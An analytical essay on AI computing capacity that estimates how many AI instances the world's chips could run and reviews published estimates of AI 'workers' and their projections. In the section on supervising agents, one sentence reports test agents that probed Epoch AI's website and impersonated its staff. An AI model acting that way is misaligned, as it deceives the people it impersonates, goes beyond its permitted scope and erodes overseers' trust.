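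These shares have probably risen since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At the start of the year, Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion a quarter on a fleet of roughly 1.2 million H100e, or about $1.15 per H100e-hour. Its third-quarter spending would pay for about 4 million H100e at that price, or 2.3 million at $2 per H100e-hour. The higher price may be closer to what Anthropic pays for its newest capacity, because rents rose during 2026.

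### What uses the rest

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. They rent much of it out, including to OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very few chips.

Recommendation systems are probably one of the largest other uses. Meta uses large neural networks to choose the posts and advertisements people see, making trillions of recommendations a day. On Epoch AI's central estimates, Meta had about 0.8 million H100e in operation that its AI lab didn't use. Google had about 1.8 million outside DeepMind, though it rented some of these to other companies, including Anthropic.

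Some of the remaining chips run language models. Smaller developers serve their own models, and cloud companies serve open ones such as Kimi and DeepSeek. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI leaves that capacity out of OpenAI's total, though it could add up to 25%. More instances of OpenAI's models may therefore be running than OpenAI's own chips could support. Image and video generation, robotics and biology use more of the capacity, and nobody has published a full breakdown.

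### Research and inference

OpenAI divided its 2025 computing spending roughly evenly between research, which includes training, and inference, with about $8 billion of the $16.3 billion going to research. In 2024, research received a larger share of its computing. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research in 2025 and $2.7 billion, or about 40% of the total, on inference.

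If all five developers had used half of their chips for inference, about 3 million H100e, a fifth of the chips in operation, would have been serving their models at the end of 2025. The assumption is weakest for Google and Meta, because the share each uses for inference is unknown.

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates don't split chip use between inference and other work for 2026, but revenue gives some indication, since developers earn most of it by running models. Anthropic's annualised revenue reportedly rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to nearly $45 billion by May 2026, while its quarterly spending on computing only doubled. Inference therefore probably took a larger share of its chips, although fuller use of the chips or higher prices could also explain some of the gap. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled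 in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. Its computing budget was growing at about the same rate, so there is less reason to think its split changed much.

Research and inference also overlap. Researchers use coding agents, and each agent is a running instance whether its compute is counted as research or inference. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about once a month. Reinforcement learning also runs many instances, because the model has to attempt tasks before the developer can reward good attempts.

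A developer can also move chips from research to inference. OpenAI could have roughly doubled the number of instances serving users in 2025 by stopping all research, but it would then have had no new models to sell. A company can therefore run more instances than it would normally choose to.

### Why average use is lower

Epoch AI's capacity figures include idle chips, so the utilisation u in the throughput bound has to account for them. Several factors keep u below 1.

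Demand rises and falls over the day. A company that wants to serve everyone at the busiest hour needs enough chips for that hour, and some of them have nothing to do at night. It also needs spare capacity for sudden bursts and broken machines. If average demand is 60% of the peak and the company keeps 20% of its chips free even at the peak, then

u = 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48

These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows how a well-run service can use less than half of its capacity on average.

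Spare capacity is useful because delays grow quickly as a system fills up. In a simple queueing model where jobs arrive at random and share a machine equally, the average job takes 1 / (1 − load) times as long as on an empty machine. That is twice as long at 50% load, five times at 80% and ten times at 90%. Real racks slow down less at low loads, because instances share each read of the weights. Large fleets need to keep a smaller share of their capacity in reserve than small ones, since random bursts from different users partly cancel out. The daily cycle in demand doesn't cancel out this way unless users are spread across time zones.

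Companies can raise u by moving demand to quiet hours. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced users' quotas at peak times and offered incentives to use its models at other times. If such measures raised average demand from 60% to 75% of the peak, the same chips would do 25% more work. Jobs that can wait, including research experiments, can run on chips that would otherwise still be idle.

According to Epoch AI, research tends to use chips less fully than final training runs do, because chips sit idle between experiments and jobs fail or need debugging.

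The number of instances running at once depends on the time of day. The company in the example runs 80% of the instances its chips could support at the busiest hour, and 48% on average over a whole day.

### How many tokens the chips could produce

In May 2026, Epoch AI extended its estimate for one rack to all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Those sales came to about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, enough for 48,000 racks. Together, the chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

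The second column below gives Epoch AI's results. Dividing them by 35 tokens per second gives the number of instances generating tokens at once. The last column adds the input tokens the chips would process in the same time.

| Input per request (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Generating instances | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 180 billion |
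| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 160 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 65 billion |

The instance counts inherit all the assumptions behind the token estimates:

- Every GB200 and GB300 sold is installed in a 72-chip rack and spends all its time serving one model, so s and u are both 1.
- The model is Kimi K2.6, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit caches.
- Every request has 1,000 output tokens, and the chips process its whole input from the beginning, without reusing an earlier cache.
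- Speculative decoding works as well for all users as in the best current systems.
- Full racks lose the same proportion of their rated speed as the mostly much smaller systems in the benchmark runs.
- Each instance gets 35 tokens per second, including the time spent reading its input.
- All other chips, including Google's TPUs and Nvidia's older GPUs, do nothing.

Some of these assumptions make the count too high. The best comparable measurements on a GB200 rack imply about 2,800 instances per rack with 8,000-token inputs, not 11,000, so 48,000 racks could run about 130 million instances instead of 570 million. A larger model than Kimi would lower the count further. Installation delays also matter more here than for the whole stock, because the GB200 and GB300 were the newest chips. Overheating delayed many GB200 installations for months in early 2025.

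Other assumptions make the estimate too low. If agents reuse their caches, a rack can serve about 800 instances with 128,000 tokens of context, so the 48,000 racks could run about 38 million instances instead of 14 million. The estimate also leaves out the world's other chips, which hold 60% of computing capacity. If each unit of Blackwell's 8-bit capacity serves 2.7 times as many agents as a unit of other chips' capacity, as Li's index implied for mid-2026, including those chips would raise the totals by about half, which is less than their share of capacity suggests.

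The largest correction comes from s and u. If a fifth of the Blackwell chips serve the leading developers' models and produce half of their possible output on average, the counts fall by a factor of ten, to 57 million, 17 million and 1.4 million. The one-fifth share comes from the rough estimate for the whole stock, and the half is a guess.

### How many tokens people use

Google said its products were handling 1.2 billion tokens per second, according to Epoch AI, which thinks this very likely includes both input and output. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, about 130 million tokens per second would be output. The research newsletter Exponential View put the total for all companies at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second.

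Epoch AI compares the demand figure of 5 billion with its supply estimates of 20 billion and 6 billion and concludes that the chips could handle all of the world's tokens at short and medium context lengths. But the demand figure counts all tokens processed, while the supply figures count only output. Counting all tokens, demand was about 3% of what the Blackwell chips could process at the two shorter lengths and 8% at the longest, so the chips could have handled all of it even with 128,000-token inputs if they had done nothing else.

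Demand may soon use up that margin. Google's token count and Exponential View's total have both grown about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expects the capacity to serve a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would grow 2.9-fold each year. Demand would use all the Blackwell capacity in a little over three years at the shorter context lengths and a little over two at the longest. If research, other uses and idle time left only a tenth of the capacity available, demand would reach the limit in a little over a year at 8,000 tokens of context and in about three months at 128,000.

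However, total tokens can overstate the growth in work because they include input that the chips reuse from a cache. If reused input makes up a growing share of the total, demand on the chips' arithmetic units rises by less than the tenfold increase in tokens.

Another way to estimate demand is from how much programmers might use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly allows some engineers to spend $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. About 14 million software engineers worldwide use AI daily. At those two rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The upper figure is eight times the Blackwell chips' output with 128,000-token inputs.

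That upper figure is unrealistic for now. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 a day, they would spend about $1.5 trillion a year. The $300 is also a limit Apple sets for some of its engineers, and many of them may use much less.

Forecasts of demand vary widely. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) projects that agents will increase token use 24-fold by 2030. If that growth starts in 2026, it averages 2.2-fold a year, slower than the recent growth in supply. But a move from chat to agents can raise demand very quickly. Quartz (2026) reported that researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that agentic coding tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary code reasoning and chat.

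### Is there a shortage?

GPU rental prices rose sharply in the spring of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a run on GPUs at cloud companies and reported that the price of renting an H100 for a year was up 40%. The investor Tunguz wrote that one index of B200 rents rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry wasn't buying enough computing to meet full demand, even though the largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion that year.

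Rationing is stronger evidence than a price rise that some customers can't get what they want at the price on offer. A price rise shows that demand outgrew supply at the old price, but customers who pay the new price can still get chips. Anthropic rationed use by lowering its quotas at peak hours. Its subscriptions have a fixed monthly price, so it can't rely on price to reduce use when demand exceeds capacity. The lower quotas date from the first half of 2026, so they can't show how tight capacity was by the end of the year.

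Rents were still high in the autumn. Observer reported that by November, some customers renewing contracts for Hopper chips were paying up to twice their original rate. Without a long contract, an H100 cost $2 to $12 an hour, with a median near $3.39, according to *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), published on the website of a company that rents out H100s. The range is too wide to establish a trend, but the prices are high for a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. In August 2025, an H100 cost about $1.30 an hour on a long contract.

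Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, starting in October 2026, for 110,000 GPUs, according to Epoch AI, which presumes they are Blackwells. That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, around three times the August 2025 price of a long contract for a GB200 or GB300. The deal may include other services, and its length would affect the price. But Google probably owns more AI chips than any other company, and it is unlikely to have agreed to pay a competitor that much if it could have got enough chips elsewhere in time.

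Companies that need many recent chips quickly therefore face a shortage, but this doesn't show that the world lacks the hardware to process today's tokens. Much of the stock is committed under long contracts or used for other work, and the leading developers want chips for research as well as for serving users. In May, Goldman Sachs expected chips to stay scarce for 12 to 18 months. In November, Epoch AI still said that demand for AI chips exceeded supply.

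Token prices fell by nearly 60% between May and November, according to Nvidia, although Epoch AI had predicted that scarcity would make tokens from large models more expensive. An average price can fall even if the best models become more expensive, provided that enough users switch to cheaper ones.

### Whether smaller models can absorb the demand

The main objection to forecasts of a severe shortage is that users can move to smaller models, which take less chip time per token. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the average chip time per token has to fall by a factor of 2.9 a year for capacity to keep up with demand. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a threefold yearly fall in the cost of a given benchmark score to better algorithms, which would be just enough.

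Epoch AI thinks this substitution has arguably made the recent growth in tokens possible. It expects companies to reserve the largest models for work that justifies a high price, such as coding.

Coding agents are harder to move to smaller models because a small gain in reliability can justify a higher price. Their long contexts also make them the most demanding instances to serve. Cheaper tokens create new uses. Axios describes this as a Jevons paradox, in which total spending rises because use grows faster than the cost of each use falls.

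Smaller models can therefore prevent a general shortage without ending the competition for chips to run the most capable ones. The number of instances running at once would keep rising, but more of them would be small models. A company that wanted more instances of the most capable model would still have to outbid other users, take chips from research or wait for new ones.

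## Published estimates of the number of AI instances

Published estimates of how many AIs could run at once range from 300,000 to almost 2 billion. They are based on different numbers of chips and different speeds, and several are given in human-worker equivalents instead of instances. Breaking each estimate down into the terms of the throughput bound removes much of the disagreement.

### Reusing the chips that trained a model

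Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy, so the chips that trained it can run many copies afterwards. Holden Karnofsky argued from this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems with merely human abilities could come to outnumber people. He imagined a human-level system, developed around 2036, that takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computation used for training would be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million years. He concluded that the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

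That figure is a total amount of work, so the number of copies running at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the same chips could run 320 million copies at once. Finishing in 100 days would take 3.65 times as many chips, which could run about 1.2 billion copies. The 100-day run would need about 145 million H100e working at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, but companies had bought only about 40 million by the end of September 2026.

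The computing power needed to run each instance is the least reliable input. Karnofsky set it at a tenth of the central estimate in Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of how much a transformative AI would need. Today's models use much less. When Kimi K2.6 writes 35 tokens per second, applying its weights takes about 2.2 × 10¹² operations per second, about 1/45 of Karnofsky's figure. But Kimi can't do everything that a remote worker can, and a system that could might need more.

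For language models, the argument can be made without guessing the running cost. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter (another word for a weight) for each token of training text: 2 to run the token through the model and 4 to work out how to adjust the weights. Generating a token takes only 2. If a model has P parameters and trains on D tokens in T seconds, its chips perform 6 × P × D / T operations per second. A copy that generates v tokens per second needs 2 × P × v. Therefore

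copies = (6 × P × D / T) / (2 × P × v) = 3D / (T × v)

The model's size cancels out. With 15 trillion training tokens, 100 days of training (8.64 million seconds) and 10 tokens per second for each copy, the chips could run about 520,000 copies. Ten tokens per second is about 460 words a minute, a little faster than the 380 words a minute that Epoch AI uses for human thinking speed.

The formula assumes that chips reach the same share of their rated speed in training and in inference. The share is usually lower in inference, because the arithmetic units are as busy during prefill as in training but have to wait for data from memory during decode. Dean assumes that training runs at 40% of rated speed, while Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30% for OpenAI's inference. Those values reduce the estimate from 520,000 copies to between 65,000 and 390,000.

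A working copy also has to process input tokens. If it processes eight for each output token and can't reuse a cache, it does nine tokens' worth of arithmetic per output token, which reduces the estimate from 520,000 copies to 58,000. This correction partly overlaps with the previous one, since processing input uses the arithmetic units well. Lower precision raises the estimate. A GB200 performs twice as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 8, so a model trained at 8 bits and served at 4 could have up to twice as many copies.

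### Why later models should have more copies

*Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many human-level AIs could run when the technology first arrives, collects three earlier estimates. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, calculated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the chips that trained it:

1. Training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, so the chips performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.
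2. A common rule for efficient training sets the number of training tokens at 20 times the number of parameters. That implies about 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.
3. Generating a token then takes 1 trillion operations, so the chips can produce 3 million tokens per second.
4. At 10 tokens per second each, that is enough for 300,000 copies.

The formula 3D / (T × v) gives the same answer. *Counting AGIs* shows the arithmetic with 2 × 10²⁵ training operations and 2 operations per parameter for each training token, but Davidson's results require 3 × 10²⁵ training operations and 6 per parameter for each token. In an interview, Davidson gave the speed as 10 words per second, or about 13 tokens per second, which would lower the count to 230,000.

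Davidson expected the number of copies to grow with each generation. He assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times as many parameters as GPT-4 and train on ten times as much data, and that GPT-6 would be scaled up from GPT-5 by the same factors. These assumptions give 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. Each step multiplies the training computation by 100 but the computation needed to run a copy by only 10, so ten times as many copies can run on the training chips.

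Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected faster growth in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that better algorithms would keep the cost per token roughly constant even as models improved, as they had between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A hundredfold increase in computing would then support a hundred times as many copies, compared with ten times as many under Davidson's assumption. Aschenbrenner estimated perhaps 100 million human-equivalents for the first human-level AI. His argument depends on the current best model staying cheap to run, but Gundlach and colleagues found that costs were rising.

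Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that a developer could run "millions of instances" of a powerful model on the resources used to train it, given the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each instance would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He gave no calculation, but the number can be checked with the formula. *Counting AGIs* projects that the largest training run in 2027 will use 3.9 × 10²⁷ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, that run would use about 114 trillion training tokens. If training takes 100 days, the same chips can generate about 39 million tokens per second, enough to run 3.9 million copies at 10 tokens per second each.

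Whether the copies can also run that fast depends on what "human speed" means. The chips could run only 480,000 copies at ten times human thinking speed, which is about 82 tokens per second, and 48,000 at 100 times. But Amodei was comparing how quickly models and people read and write a page, and said a model writes one in perhaps 20 seconds. If a page has 500 words, that is about 33 tokens per second, which allows 1.2 million copies. His number and speed are therefore compatible, provided the comparison is with human writing.

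*Counting AGIs* multiplies Amodei's estimate of millions of instances by his estimate of their speed advantage over humans to get hundreds of millions of human-equivalents. Under the same definition of speed, this counts an AI that types quickly as many workers, even though people spend much of their working day thinking. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats both figures and adds that slow responses from the physical world or from the software an instance uses may keep it from working at full speed.

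One calculation in *Counting AGIs*, from a 2023 report by Davidson, gives a far larger number than the rest. It considers a year in which the world's chips perform 10³⁷ operations, a tenth of which go to running AI researchers at 10¹⁶ operations per second each. That is enough for about 3 trillion researchers. The scenario would require at least 160 trillion H100e, about 4 million times the stock in September 2026, so it illustrates how the method scales and is not a forecast for the near future.

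All of these estimates except Aschenbrenner's assume that a model runs only on the chips used to train it, although a company could rent more. *Counting AGIs* defends this assumption by arguing that rival companies would compete for the same chips and that a government might restrict a human-level model to secure sites. It also cites an Epoch AI finding that developers do best when they split their computing about equally between training and inference. A developer that did this and then stopped training could run twice as many copies as the formula gives.

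### AI 2027

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* starts from memory bandwidth instead of training computation. In the forecast, a leading company uses 6% of its chips to run AI researchers at the end of 2027. The summary gives about 1 million copies, each running at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second. The detailed table gives 600,000 copies, each running at 430 tokens per second. Since 500 words is about 650 tokens, the total output implied by the summary is 2.5 times that in the table.

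The forecast puts human thinking at 10 words per second. By Epoch AI's figure of 380 words per minute (about 6 per second), 500 words per second would be about 80 times human speed.

The 6% comes to about 1 million H100e. Dean assumes that the company has designed its own inference chip by then, with a bandwidth of 720 TB per second and 17.8 TB of memory. He works out two extreme ways to serve a model with 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 of these chips:

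| | Most copies | Fastest copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sharing one set of weights | 1 | 10 |
| Copies in each batch | 440 | 10 |
| Total copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second in total | 20 million | 1.35 million |

Running each copy 30 times as fast reduces the number of copies by a factor of 440, because small batches use most of the bandwidth to reread the weights. Dean guesses that the company would compromise, giving about equal weight to speed and the number of copies. He also expects better algorithms to shrink the model from 10 trillion parameters in early 2027 to 2 trillion by the end of the year, which partly explains why both the number of copies and their speed rise.

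Dean's example assumes a context of 20,000 tokens and a 25 GB cache for each copy. That is 1.25 MB per token, about 36 times as much as Kimi K2.6 needs, so the cache assumption is cautious. The bandwidth assumption is optimistic, because Dean uses the chip's full rated bandwidth instead of the roughly 30% that real systems achieve.

Dean's detailed table implies 0.6 copies per H100e at 430 tokens per second. In SemiAnalysis' measurements, a GB200 rack running Kimi served about 0.23 copies per H100e at 141 tokens per second. Dean expects more than twice as many copies for the same computing capacity, each running three times as fast. His hypothetical chip has twice the bandwidth of an H100 for each unit of computing, which explains only part of the difference. So far, his forecast of the number of chips has been much closer to the actual number than his forecast of copies and speed is to measured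 performance.

### Human-equivalent workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI asked how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could deploy on tasks its models could already do. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* first estimates the number of tokens in two ways.

The hardware estimate assumes that OpenAI ran models on about 480,000 H100e, which could perform roughly 10²⁵ operations a day. Because the size of GPT-5 is uncertain, the estimate uses a range of 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. The usage estimate starts with about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each and adds a quarter for companies that use the model through its programming interface (API), for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 19 trillion.

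Epoch AI then converts tokens into workers:

- At 240,000 tokens for a working day of human thinking, 19 trillion tokens a day equal the work of 80 million people.
- In tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. An eight-hour day then takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens equal 2.4 million to 24 million people.

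The combined median is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI's abstract for the same post describes the result as "tens of millions", which is within the interval but well above the median.

The figure of 7 million is close to the number of instances calculated from the tokens, but only by coincidence. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is 220 million per second. If all of them were output, they would keep 6.3 million instances generating at 35 tokens per second. If eight out of nine were input, the number of instances would be about 700,000.

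Epoch AI compares its method with one that divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, which it puts at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The brain method gives about 100,000 workers, which Epoch AI describes as 500 times smaller than its own estimate. The median estimate of 7 million, however, is only about 70 times larger. Part of this gap arises because the brain method counts brains that run around the clock, each of which could fill three eight-hour shifts. Adjusting for this brings the gap closer to 20-fold.

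In a simpler conversion based on prices, Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that half an hour on an H100 does as much as an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already solve. He takes Nvidia's installed capacity at the end of 2024, about 4 million H100e, as the world total. Those chips could do 8 million hours of human work every hour, which he compares with about 1 billion knowledge workers. But people work only about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so chips running continuously would do the work of about 34 million full-time workers. That is about 3% of the world's knowledge workers, four times the share without this adjustment.

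The two estimates are close per unit of hardware. Milkweed's rate implies that each H100e does 6 eight-hour days of work per day, and Epoch AI's median implies about 15.

The number of workers one instance equals depends mostly on the conversion used. The table below applies three conversions to an instance that generates 35 tokens per second for 24 hours, or about 3 million tokens.

| Conversion | One worker's day | Workers per instance |
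|---|---|---|
| Hours of running time | 8 hours | 3 |
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 12.6 |
| Tokens needed for METR's software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 0.4 to 3.8 |

Counting weekends raises every figure by 40%, so the 3 in the top row becomes the 4.2 that Li and Bye use. Running time doesn't measure how much an instance gets done, and a comparison by thinking speed assumes that every token is equally useful. The conversion from METR's tasks is the only one that measures finished work, but it covers only software tasks that GPT-5 could complete. Time that instances spend waiting lowers all three figures. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) uses the term "digital employee" only for agents that can work 40 hours a week on their own, because chat-style tools spend most of their time waiting for the user's next command.

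### Hundreds of millions of agents

Li and Bye published the largest recent estimate on 2 October 2026. They treat HBM as the bottleneck in chip production and use projected shipments from 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could build. They then multiply this by the number of agents each chip can run at once. The full report behind their summary gives a total of 33 million to 171 million agents using frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

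Li and Bye count each agent as 4.2 full-time employees, which makes the agents equivalent to about 140 million to 700 million employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

The count is much higher with a more efficient model. Li and Bye estimate 1.9 billion agents using serving benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Together, these agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

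NVIDIA's figure of 57.5 agents per GB300 chip for the same model allows a rough check on the hardware. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need 33 million chips, or about 83 million H100e. Dean's forecast implies that 96 million H100e will be added to the stock from 2025 to 2027, so the 1.9 billion figure is plausible, though Li and Bye may have used a different benchmark. With 33 million chips, their range for frontier models is only one to five agents per chip.

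The gap between frontier models and DeepSeek is therefore a factor of 11 to 58. Larger models and longer contexts could explain much of it. The report also uses the cost of an hour of agent work. If that cost is based on customer prices, it includes the developers' profit and makes frontier agents look more demanding than they are.

Both estimates assign every chip to agents, so s in the throughput bound is 1. In a separate revenue calculation, Li and Bye assume that 20% of the computing serves paying customers. If agents ran on only that share, there would be 7 million to 34 million frontier agents, working as many hours as 28 million to 144 million employees. Delays in building data centres would also delay some of the hardware until after 2027.

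Li and Bye use the revenue calculation to test whether customers would pay for so many agents. At current API prices, the 20% would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye conclude that companies may be building for even faster growth, and that the supply of agents could exceed demand.

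A reader, Duane McMullen, objected to the assumption that prices would stay at current levels, because they have been falling by about half every quarter. Epoch AI's own estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall in cost is close to his figure, at about 47% a quarter. Five more quarters at that rate would cut the revenue from today's capabilities to between $110 billion and $220 billion. Customers would probably have moved to better and more expensive models by then, so actual revenue should be somewhere between the results of the two calculations. McMullen also pointed out that cheaper AI makes it more likely that knowledge work will shift to it.

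### Agents that people have counted

Observed numbers are much smaller. In September 2026, Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. That count excludes its customers' agents and any that its staff ran elsewhere.

Those agents probably used little of Anthropic's hardware. A GB200 rack running Kimi with full cache reuse can serve an estimated 800 instances with 128,000 tokens of context each, so 30,000 instances would take about 38 racks, or 6,800 H100e. Anthropic probably had between 2.3 million and 4 million H100e in that quarter. Even if its own model needed 20 times as much chip time as Kimi, the agents would have used 3% to 6% of that capacity.

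Token use at Meta suggests a similar number. Epoch AI puts it at about 1 million output tokens per employee per day, which across 85,000 employees averages about 980,000 tokens per second. At 35 tokens per second per instance, that is an average of about 28,000 instances generating at once, with more during working hours.

The same conversion gives a worldwide estimate. If a ninth of Exponential View's 5 billion tokens per second are output, about 16 million instances were generating at any moment, most of them presumably answering short requests. This average is inferred from token use and depends on a guessed ratio of input to output tokens. Assuming half the speed per instance would double the estimate.

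### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Year | Chips | Model | Tokens per second per copy | Context (tokens) | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | 2022 | Those that trained the model, around 2036 | Hypothetical human-level AI | Not specified | Not specified | Several hundred million for a year each | Years of running time |
| Davidson | About 2023 | Those that trained GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 10 | Ignored | 300,000 | Generating copies |
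| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | A future developer's inference chips | Future human-level AI | Human speed, later 10 times | Ignored | Perhaps 100 million | Human-equivalents |
| Amodei | 2024 | Those that trained the model, about 2027 | Future powerful AI | 10 to 100 times human speed | Not specified | Millions | Instances |
| Dean | 2025 | 6% of one company's, late 2027 | 2 trillion parameters | 430 | 20,000 | 600,000 (1 million in the summary) | Generating copies |
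| Epoch AI | 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | GPT-5 | Not used | Not used | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) | Human-equivalent workers |
| Milkweed | End of 2024 (chips) | All of Nvidia's | Models of the time | Not used | Not used | 8 million | Hours of human work per hour |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | All GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 35 | 8,000 to 128,000 | 570 million to 14 million | Generating instances |
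| Li and Bye | 2026 | All those built with HBM shipped from 2025 to 2027 | Frontier models | Not stated in the summary | Not stated in the summary | 33 million to 171 million | Running sessions |
| Li and Bye | 2026 | The same | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not stated in the summary | Not stated in the summary | 1.9 billion | Running sessions |
| Anthropic | 2026 | One internal platform | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | About 30,000 | Observed agents |

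Dean's estimate of 600,000 copies and Li and Bye's estimate of 1.9 billion agents are for nearly the same date but differ by a factor of about 3,200. Li and Bye count all the world's new chips, roughly 83 times as many as the 1 million H100e that Dean allocates to AI researchers. If Li and Bye's agents run at about 30 tokens per second, the minimum in NVIDIA's benchmark, Dean's copies are 14 times as fast. On that assumption, chips and speed together account for a factor of about 1,200, which leaves a factor of less than 3 for all the differences in models, caches and hardware.

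Context explains much of the spread within Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi, and the early estimates leave it out. This omission mattered less when most users asked short questions. By August 2026, long sessions with coding agents dominated traffic on production systems, according to Quilici and colleagues. An estimate that leaves out context is therefore more likely to be too high now than it was in 2023.

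### Are instances labour?

The main objection to using these counts as estimates of labour is that running an agent for an hour doesn't guarantee an hour's useful work. In November 2026, Kelly Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Errors also accumulate over long tasks, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in 37% of attempts.

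Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers covers only tasks that AI can already do. For those tasks, failed attempts can be affordable. GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 to debug code that takes an engineer an hour, while the engineer would cost $50 to $100. Even at $10 per attempt and $50 for the engineer, a company could pay for five attempts for the price of one engineer-hour. AI should also be able to do more tasks as models improve. In an Epoch AI and Ipsos survey of 1,106 employed American adults, one in five said that AI now does work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor.

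Repeated attempts only help if someone can tell which one succeeded. As an invented example, if a person needed six minutes to check each hour of an agent's work, an agent running nonstop would need almost 17 hours of checking a week. One full-time supervisor could handle 2.4 agents, so checking 33 million to 171 million agents would take 14 million to 72 million people. At that rate, supervision could limit useful work before hardware did.

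Developers can reduce the burden of supervising agents by having models check each other's work, but the checkers use chips too. If every agent needed a checker half the time, a third of the running instances would be checkers. Leaving agents unsupervised is also risky. In October 2026, agents being tested by an organisation other than Epoch AI probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, though they didn't get access to private data.

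Some work also can't be divided among millions of agents. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by how well people and machines can divide, coordinate and recombine their work. A standard formula from parallel computing, Amdahl's law, shows how severe this limit can be. If a share p of a project can be split among N agents and the rest has to happen in sequence, the project speeds up by a factor of

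1 / (1 − p + p / N)

When 95% of the work can be split among agents, 20 agents finish it about 10 times as fast as one, but a million agents finish it only 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5% takes as long as it would with one agent.

This limit applies to a single project. Most of an economy's work consists of separate tasks, such as answering different customers or repairing different programs, and Amodei points out that the copies can work independently on unrelated tasks. For a large research project, a developer can run fewer copies at a higher speed, which shortens the steps that must happen in sequence. That is why Dean's company gives up so many copies for speed, although SemiAnalysis' measurements of Kimi show that running faster on today's hardware greatly reduces the number of copies.

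## Projections to 2030

Projecting the number of instances to 2030 takes a starting count and three growth factors:

N(2030) = N(2025) × growth in hardware × growth in efficiency / growth in work per instance

Work per instance is the extra chip time that larger models and longer contexts need.

Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips imply that these chips could run 14 million to 570 million generating instances at the end of 2025, depending on context length. For inputs of 25,000 tokens, the figure is 170 million. All three figures assume that the chips run only Kimi K2.6, at 35 tokens per second for each instance.

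### Three hardware paths

The fast path assumes that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI expects for serving a fixed model. Capacity could grow closer to 4.1-fold a year while memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, but slower growth in arithmetic throughput limits it in the long run.

The middle projection uses a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, which matches the growth in quarterly chip sales since 2024. The stock of chips grows 98-fold in five years if that rate applies to the stock itself, and about 106-fold if it applies to sales.

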